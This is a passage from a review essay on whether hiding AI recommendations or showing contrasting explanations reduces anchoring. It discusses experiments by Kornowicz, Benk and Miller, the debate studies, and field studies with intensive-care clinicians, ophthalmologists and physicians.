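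Kornowicz did not report results separately for individuals the model got wrong, so his experiment does not contradict the finding that people agree with fewer wrong predictions when they can't see them. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. With groups of this size, it had a good chance of detecting only Brier score differences of roughly 0.05 or more, and Le and colleagues' improvement was 0.023. But the group that had to request evidence did worse than the others, so there is no sign of a benefit that a larger experiment would have confirmed.

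The number of possible answers also matters. With evidence about three price classes, people can see which of the two alternatives is better supported. Kornowicz's task had only two answers, so the evidence for and against was one complete attribution with its entries sorted by sign. His experiment tested the effect of withholding the recommendation but could not test whether separate attributions for several outcomes help.

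His participants also had to read up to 20 pieces of evidence and combine them into a probability, compared with six for each class of house. Many of the 20, such as whether a person ate meat, had almost no effect on the model. Someone who saw the model's probability, such as 73 per cent, did not have to combine the evidence herself.

Kornowicz points out that Le and colleagues' interface displayed the evidence for "low price" by default, which could itself have anchored people. His own interface avoided this by showing nothing until people asked, but then some never looked. (His slider started at 50 per cent in every group, which may have been a weak anchor too.)

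The results on speed are less contradictory than they seem, because reading evidence takes time whether or not a recommendation comes with it. Le and colleagues compared their tool with a prediction that came with evidence. In Kornowicz's experiment, the group with both a recommendation and evidence was the slowest, at 57 seconds.

Withholding the recommendation may also make AI support less helpful to clinicians. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 medical providers a limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. A simulated AI system that only summarised the patient's information did not significantly improve their decisions compared with no AI. A summary plus a recommendation did, although some recommendations were wrong. The two kinds of support did not differ significantly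 from each other, so the experiment does not establish that the recommendation caused the improvement. The recommendation also appeared at the end of each case, when many providers had already made an initial decision, so it served more to check their judgement than to anchor it.

### A lower threshold for saying yes

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for an effect that accuracy would not show. They used signal detection theory to measure people's sensitivity and their criterion, which is the amount of evidence they required before saying yes.

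The task was a word puzzle in which participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present among them. If they thought it was, they also picked out the words that belonged to it. The puzzles contained misleading cues. In an invented example, Mars, Mercury and Saturn look like planets, but Mars might belong with chocolate bars and the other two with makes of car. GPT-4 had generated the AI's answers in advance, and the researchers arranged for 70 per cent of them to be right.

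Benk and Miller recruited 320 people in the United Kingdom and analysed the answers of 290. Each person did 10 puzzles with feedback and then 10 without. A control group had no AI. For each of the other groups, the table shows its criterion minus the control group's. A negative number means people in that group said yes on less evidence than the control group did.

| What people saw | Change in criterion | p-value |
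|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 | 0.002 |
| Recommendation, explanation and uncertainty | −0.34 | below 0.001 |
| Recommendation and tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 | below 0.001 |
| Tools to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 | 0.137 |

Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the five groups. People who explored without a recommendation took longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, while people who saw only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds.

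Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a "hidden bias" by lowering people's standard of evidence, and that hypothesis-driven support preserves the standard they would apply on their own. Most importantly for contrasting attributions, adding alternatives to a recommendation did not visibly undo this drop. The criterion fell by 0.19 with a recommendation alone and by 0.21 when people could also explore other interpretations. Adding an explanation seems to have made the drop larger, as one would expect if it makes the recommended answer more persuasive.

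#### How firm the comparison is

The shift of −0.09 was not statistically significant. Its standard error was 0.06, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.21 to +0.03. The true shift could be zero or as large as the one that a recommendation produced.

The more useful test compares the groups with AI support directly. The criterion was 0.10 higher with exploration alone than with a recommendation alone. If the groups were of similar size, the standard error of the difference between any two should also be about 0.06, so the interval around this estimate would run from about −0.02 to +0.22, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

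Comparing people who explored alternatives with a recommendation to people who explored them without one comes closest to isolating the recommendation's effect, because the two groups differed mainly in whether they saw the AI's answer. Their criteria differed by 0.12, which is borderline statistically significant. The evidence that removing the recommendation helps is therefore weaker than it looks in the table, where only one of the two rows is marked with a small p-value.

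The finding that alternatives didn't undo the shift calls for the same caution. Adding exploration to a recommendation changed the criterion by −0.02, with an interval from about −0.14 to +0.10. The experiment therefore can't exclude a benefit of 0.10, which would cancel about half of the recommendation's effect.

#### Whether a lower threshold is worse

Benk and Miller warn that a low threshold raises the risk of false accusations when, for example, a forensic analyst is identifying suspects. But participants' thresholds were very high at baseline, with a criterion of 1.16, where 0 would mean no preference for either answer. People may have been reluctant to say yes because they then had to pick out the words.

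Suppose a person has a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of 1.16, and half of the puzzles contain the theme. She finds the theme in only 25 per cent of the puzzles that have it, and sees one in 5 per cent of those that don't, which makes her right 60 per cent of the time. If her criterion falls by 0.34, as it did with a recommendation and an explanation, those figures become 37 and 9 per cent, and she is right 64 per cent of the time. (The 1.16 comes from a statistical model, so the control group's actual average may have been somewhat different.)

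Whether the shift is an improvement then depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The shift would be bad if saying yes meant accusing someone of a crime. But if saying yes meant ordering a scan for a possible embolism, a doctor who started out this strict would miss three-quarters of the clots, so becoming less strict would probably be an improvement.

#### Whether the shift is anchoring

A general shift towards yes is also different from a pull towards the AI's answer. Suppose an anchored person's criterion falls by 0.5 when the AI says yes and rises by 0.5 when it says no. If the AI gives each answer equally often, her average shift is about zero, even though she is strongly anchored.

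Conversely, the criterion can shift a lot even when a person mostly ignores the AI. The strict person in the example above says yes to 25 per cent of puzzles with the theme and 5 per cent of those without it. Suppose she now adopts the AI's answer in one puzzle out of ten, chosen at random, and otherwise decides as before. If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time in both kinds of puzzle, her rates become 29.5 and 7.5 per cent, and she is slightly more accurate than before. Her criterion falls from 1.16 to 0.99, nearly the whole shift that Benk and Miller found with a recommendation, because the AI's answer is yes much more often than hers.

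So the shift could reflect anchoring, a modest and sensible use of advice, or a general readiness to see themes once an AI system is involved. Computing the criterion separately for puzzles where the AI answered yes and those where it answered no would show whether people moved towards its answers, but not whether they moved further than its accuracy justified.

Benk and Miller call recommendations a "moving anchor" because the criterion fell from the training puzzles to the test puzzles in the groups that received a recommendation, with or without an explanation. It did not fall in the control group or the group that explored without a recommendation. This pattern is consistent with anchoring that builds up over time, but also with people learning from feedback that the AI's advice was worth following, especially when the advice was "yes".

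They also report that people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but did not differ in criterion, and infer that experts are as susceptible to the bias as novices. The evidence does not establish this, because experts and novices could have the same average criterion and still respond differently to a recommendation. The participants were also members of the public, and none were forensic analysts or doctors.

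### Arguments for two answers and no recommendation

The simplest way to avoid anchoring people on an AI's answer is to give them a case for each answer without saying which one the AI prefers. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tried this with human writers in place of an AI. The writers read long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, and argued for either the right answer or a wrong answer to a question about each passage. They supported each argument with short quotations from the passage.

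The researchers then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. Workers could always search the story. For some questions they also had the quotations for both answers, and for others they had both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations raised accuracy from roughly 68 per cent to 73 per cent, but adding the arguments brought no further improvement, with accuracy at roughly 71 per cent.

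This may be partly because the writers argued persuasively for wrong answers. They earned five times as large a bonus for persuading a worker of a wrong answer as for persuading one of the right answer. Workers were slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer or had more quotations, though neither makes an answer correct. Of the 91 workers who completed a survey afterwards, 21 said they had decided to ignore the arguments, some after finding them misleading.

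A doctor might likewise get more help from the underlying findings than from polished arguments for heart failure and embolism. But the experiment can't show whether showing people two arguments reduces anchoring, because no group saw a recommendation or an argument for only one answer.

Parrish and her colleagues thought the arguments might have failed because they did not respond to each other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), writers added a rebuttal to each argument. Sixteen of the best judges from a pilot had five minutes for each decision. With a weak incentive to abstain when unsure, they answered 72 per cent of questions correctly after reading arguments and rebuttals, and 75 per cent with only the story and quotations. The difference was not statistically significant.

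Later debate experiments have been more encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges reached 84 per cent accuracy after debates between people and 74 per cent after hearing one person. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that AI debates raised people's accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, while a single AI advocate did not improve it.

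The single advocates in those two experiments argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which makes listening to one side look worse than it would with a system that is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, made a more realistic comparison by having 192 people answer difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75 per cent of the time. They told participants that the model was usually but not always correct. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

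## What professionals say and do when shown alternatives

Most participants in the experiments described so far were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. The 2019 proposal was meant for clinicians, but the studies that show them alternatives are small and mostly record what clinicians did and said, not whether their decisions improved.

### The intensive-care prototype

Wang and colleagues trained their prototype on MIMIC III, a public database of intensive-care records. The model used gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors left by the ones before. It estimated a patient's risk of many conditions at once from 833 inputs, which were seven statistics for each of 17 vital signs, calculated over each of seven time windows in the patient's first 24 hours.

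Because 833 attributions were too many to read, the researchers used Shapley values and grouped the attributions by vital sign. The screen showed the vital signs over time, the predicted risk of each condition, the attributions, and a set of counterfactual rules. For one patient, the predicted risks of a heart attack, shock, and diabetes with complications were all high, and the explanation for shock pointed to oxygen saturation and blood pressure.

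The model scored each condition separately. Clinicians saw multi-outcome attributions, but the tool did not calculate what separated one diagnosis from another.

The 14 clinicians were aged 24 to 29 and had worked for 2.9 years on average, with about two months in intensive care. Each spent about 30 minutes diagnosing one or two patients while thinking aloud, and the researchers occasionally prompted them to try a particular part of the display.

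Under the heading "Finding Alternative Hypotheses", Wang and colleagues report that most of the clinicians deliberately avoided the AI's diagnosis at first. One began with the vital signs and their attributions because he wanted his own list of possible diagnoses before the prediction could influence him. (He may not have escaped its influence entirely, since the attributions explain the model's predictions.)

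After making an initial diagnosis, the clinicians wanted to see the AI's answer so they could consider alternatives. If the predicted risk of a disease was higher than they expected, they looked for vital signs that might explain it, often skipping the attributions and checking the measurements directly. Others went back to a vital sign when they noticed that its attribution was large or surprising. One clinician found the counterfactual rules useful for ranking possible diagnoses, but some found the long rules tedious.

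The display prompted people to look again, which is mildly encouraging for the proposal. But much of the prompting came from the list of predicted risks, which a system can show without attributions. The clinicians were also comparing the AI's output with their own expectations. None of the paper's examples has a clinician comparing how one vital sign counted towards two diagnoses, which is what contrasting attributions are meant to allow.

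One clinician worked in the opposite order with his second patient, because the system had been accurate about his first. He started with the predicted risks, then read the attributions, and reached what the researchers call fallacious diagnoses. This looks like anchoring, and it happened even though the screen showed several conditions. But this was one clinician with one patient, he might have made the same mistake unaided, and he may simply have trusted a system that had just been right.

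Think-aloud sessions can show which parts of a display people use, in what order, and where they get confused. For example, one clinician thought it contradictory that systolic and diastolic blood pressure counted in opposite directions for a heart attack, which an accuracy score would not have revealed. However, every clinician had the explanations, so the sessions can't show how many alternatives they would have considered without the explanations. Talking through a diagnosis may also make people more careful, especially with at least two researchers in the room.

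### Ophthalmologists with seconds per image

The residents had time to form their own opinion first because they had half an hour for one or two patients. Bach and colleagues studied ophthalmologists at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark, who screen people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. An AI system marks signs of bleeding and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and labels each image green, yellow or red according to how many it finds. The researchers interviewed seven ophthalmologists and watched three of them at work for about four hours each.

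When all of a patient's images were green, the ophthalmologists spent about 5 seconds on each image instead of 15. One ophthalmologist criticised the system and said the colours did not matter, but still made an exception for patients whose images were all green.

Some of this is sensible, since a green label is evidence against retinopathy and healthy images may be quicker to read anyway. But the system does not screen for tumours or glaucoma, so the label gives practically no information about them. One ophthalmologist described a large tumour in an image that the system had labelled green. A doctor who searches less carefully for tumours because of the label is anchored in the strict sense.

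The researchers then designed a prototype that hides the labels until the doctor has recorded her own assessment. If she reports an abnormality, she must write down her reasons before she sees the AI's result. If she reports no abnormality and the AI has found one, the prototype shows her the AI's finding. Bach and colleagues call this last step "consider the opposite", though the doctor does less than participants in most of the psychological experiments on that strategy, who produced the opposing reasons themselves. The step mainly protects her from anchoring on her own first impression, because she has already judged the images without the AI.

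Six ophthalmologists, five of them from the first study, tried the prototype. Four thought considering the opposite would be the most helpful step for catching details they had missed. Three expected the prototype to improve diagnoses, while the other three could not imagine this because they thought their diagnoses were already as accurate as they could be. All six thought it would be useful for training inexperienced colleagues. One disliked the idea of being corrected by a system less capable than himself and compared it to a janitor lecturing an executive.

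The ophthalmologists' main worry was time. Denmark had 383 ophthalmologists for nearly 700,000 patients in 2018, or about 1,800 patients each. Two of the ophthalmologists pointed out that without the labels they would have to examine every image themselves. One said that the prototype would be the best way to work "if I had all the time in the world", and another flatly rejected writing down reasons. This is a problem for designers because the pathology experiment with a countdown suggested that hurried doctors may be the most prone to anchoring.

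The delay may be smaller than doctors fear. Bach and colleagues cite an experiment in which Fogliato and colleagues showed 19 radiologists an AI's reading of X-rays either immediately or after they had entered a provisional diagnosis. The time they took did not differ. But in Aalborg, much of the time saved comes from skimming the green images, so hiding the labels would probably slow people down.

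Bach and colleagues did not measure the prototype's effect on accuracy or speed, so the ophthalmologists' opinions about these effects are predictions. Those who doubt that their accuracy could improve may be right, but it is hard for them to judge this themselves. One ophthalmologist welcomed bias because a preliminary answer leaves her more time with the patient. The researchers suggest turning such steps on only periodically, which would take less time and might make doctors feel less like they are constantly being checked.

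### Comparing a risk score with a video

A system can also prompt experts to reconsider without showing any rival diagnosis. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed a tool that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. They observed clinicians at a hospital for 73 hours, and three clinicians there tried the tool on nine infants.

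The developers first asked clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the system, but the clinicians could not say. So the team showed them only a risk score and waited for questions. The first infant's score was 1 per cent, which matched the clinicians' own view, and they barely reacted. The second infant also scored 1 per cent, but the clinicians were slightly worried about this one, and one of them asked to see what the model had detected in the video.

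The developers responded with a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window. For the third infant, whose overall risk was 8 per cent, the graph rose near the end of the video. The clinicians replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means little by itself. They could now judge the evidence without knowing how the model worked.

The most informative case was the eighth infant. The tool put the infant's risk of cerebral palsy at 76 per cent, while the clinicians thought it was low. One clinician's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a structured assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

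Sporsem and colleagues interpret the graph as an example of Miller's evaluative AI, because it let clinicians test the prediction against their own assessment. It only partly fits that description, because the tool gave a single risk score and no evidence about rival hypotheses.

The hospital allowed the team to show the prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment, so the tool could not anchor their first judgement, though it might have anchored their second. The clinicians' closer watch on the eighth infant could have been a response to the movements they reviewed or to the number 76. It was also too early to know which assessment was right, because clinicians can usually diagnose cerebral palsy confidently only when a child is one or two years old.

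### Arguments that physicians rate and arguments they write

The Norwegian clinicians struggled to describe what they needed, which is a reason to be careful with studies that ask doctors to rate explanations. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians from two German hospitals to rate three kinds of argument about patients who had lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, syncope (fainting) and a psychogenic non-epileptic seizure, which resembles an epileptic seizure but has psychological causes.

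Software filled in fixed templates with two findings for each claim. The examples below are invented. The second and third kinds of argument also included a similar sentence about psychogenic seizures.

| Kind of argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Attribution-based | Because she bit her tongue and was confused afterwards, she most likely had an epileptic seizure. |
| Counterfactual | If she had felt dizzy beforehand and recovered at once, she would most likely have had a syncope. |
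| Exclusion-based | Because she was lying down and did not turn pale, a syncope can most likely be ruled out. |

The physicians read ten real cases, gave their own diagnosis and reasons, and then rated each argument from 1 to 5. They found the attribution-based arguments the most comprehensible and plausible. They considered none of the three kinds very complete, which surprised the researchers because the two kinds that weren't attribution-based mentioned the alternative diagnoses.

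The comparison was not quite even, which weakens this apparent evidence against contrasting explanations. When medical experts did not consider the two most influential findings relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced them with findings that the experts did consider relevant. This replacement would make an argument more plausible, and the researchers describe it only for the attribution-based arguments. Ruling out a diagnosis with two findings is also hard in this field, where, as Liedeker and colleagues note, doctors often have to combine several weak arguments.

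The physicians gave low ratings to the software's attempts to reason with alternatives, but they used alternatives in their own reasoning. In what they wrote, they most often called the case typical of its diagnosis. Excluding other diagnoses was the second most common pattern, ahead of listing symptoms. They often combined patterns, for example by describing a typical seizure and adding that nothing suggested another diagnosis.

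In interviews afterwards, the physicians said they had received no information about how reliable the predictions or explanations were. They also disliked seeing the same three kinds of argument for every patient, however simple or ambiguous the case. This fits the idea of showing alternatives only for ambiguous cases, though physicians would then have to trust the system to identify those cases.

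### Preferences for and against contrast

Studies of the general public have found mixed results on whether people like contrastive explanations. *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2023) found that people generally preferred explanations with a contrastive element, and valued them most when the prediction differed from what they expected.

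One example concerns a child who already has good childcare and applies for a nursery place. In the data, such children are put on the waiting list 54 per cent of the time and get priority only 11 per cent of the time, yet the system predicts priority for this child. According to the explanation, one might expect the waiting list, but children with good childcare almost always get priority if their health is average and their parents' employment is challenging.

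An explanation like this addresses the reader's doubt directly, which is probably why people like it. But it always resolves the conflict in favour of the prediction. Maruf and colleagues count motivating people to act on predictions among an explanation's goals, and people rated contrastive explanations at least as highly as basic ones on this goal. If the prediction is wrong, the explanation could lead someone to dismiss a justified doubt.

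However, *“Good” XAI Design*, a formative study with 87 end users, found that people valued comprehensibility most and that contrastivity "may have overall negative effects". In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025), 698 American adults ranked six kinds of explanation for an automated decision. They ranked a complete explanation, which listed all the causes, above every contrastive one for trust, usefulness and understanding.

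People's ranking of the explanations changed with the situation. For a refused loan, they preferred a counterfactual and a comparison with someone who had received a loan. When a driving app predicted a late arrival, a comparison with the person's usual journey ranked about as high as the complete explanation. People seem to have wanted the explanation that would help most with their particular problem.

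These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers compared different things. The nursery example added the contrast to a basic explanation, which gave people more information, whereas Ahn and Alikhani's contrastive explanations gave people less because they included only a few causes. Both groups may have preferred the fuller account. Of the participants who gave reasons in the larger study, 524 mentioned qualities such as being easy, clear or detailed, and only 77 mentioned the type of comparison.

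### Liking an explanation and being less anchored

In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff (2026) compared what people preferred with how an explanation affected their attitudes. He studied agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee. A full explanation of that action contains six reasons, but explaining why it did not fetch a colleague's card takes only two.

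The analysis covered answers from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none. Everyone later said which kind of explanation they preferred. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two, with no significant preference in the remaining two.

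However, people who had seen contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who had seen full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust scores were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. They were also more confident that the system had acted correctly in two of the six scenarios, and felt they understood it better in one. That last result is weak, because six independent tests have about a one in four chance of producing at least one such result by chance.

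Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who saw full explanations were less confident in the system than people who saw none. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may put people off. He also thinks that a contrastive explanation may disappoint readers when it brings up an alternative they had not considered, such as flipping a pancake by throwing it.

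People's preferences did not reliably predict how much an explanation increased their trust. Trust, perceived understanding and confidence are self-reports, and none of them measures anchoring. The systems in the scenarios behaved properly, so greater trust was appropriate. A display that raised trust equally in a faulty system would score just as well, but it would lead people to follow more wrong advice.

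People also can't easily report their own anchoring. A doctor who accepted an AI system's diagnosis of heart failure doesn't know what she would have concluded without it.

Anchoring may even distort her opinion of the display. If she has settled on heart failure, the reasons for it will seem plausible and the case for an embolism far-fetched. She may then give the embolism column a low rating even if its evidence is good.

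Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists show how approval and influence can move together. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's reading agreed with the AI less often, and they also found it less helpful. Someone who judged the two designs by helpfulness would choose the one that shows the AI's answer immediately, which is the one more likely to anchor people. (Less agreement is an improvement only if the radiologists mostly rejected readings that were wrong.)

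Doctors' preferences still affect whether they use a display at all. An ophthalmologist who finds an extra step insulting or slow will click through it, so it won't reduce her anchoring. But researchers could collect ratings and decisions in the same study. The physicians in Liedeker and colleagues' study recorded their own diagnoses before reading the arguments, so the researchers could have asked for a second diagnosis afterwards and counted the changes. They would have needed harder cases and some wrong predictions, because in eight of the ten cases every physician was right from the start.
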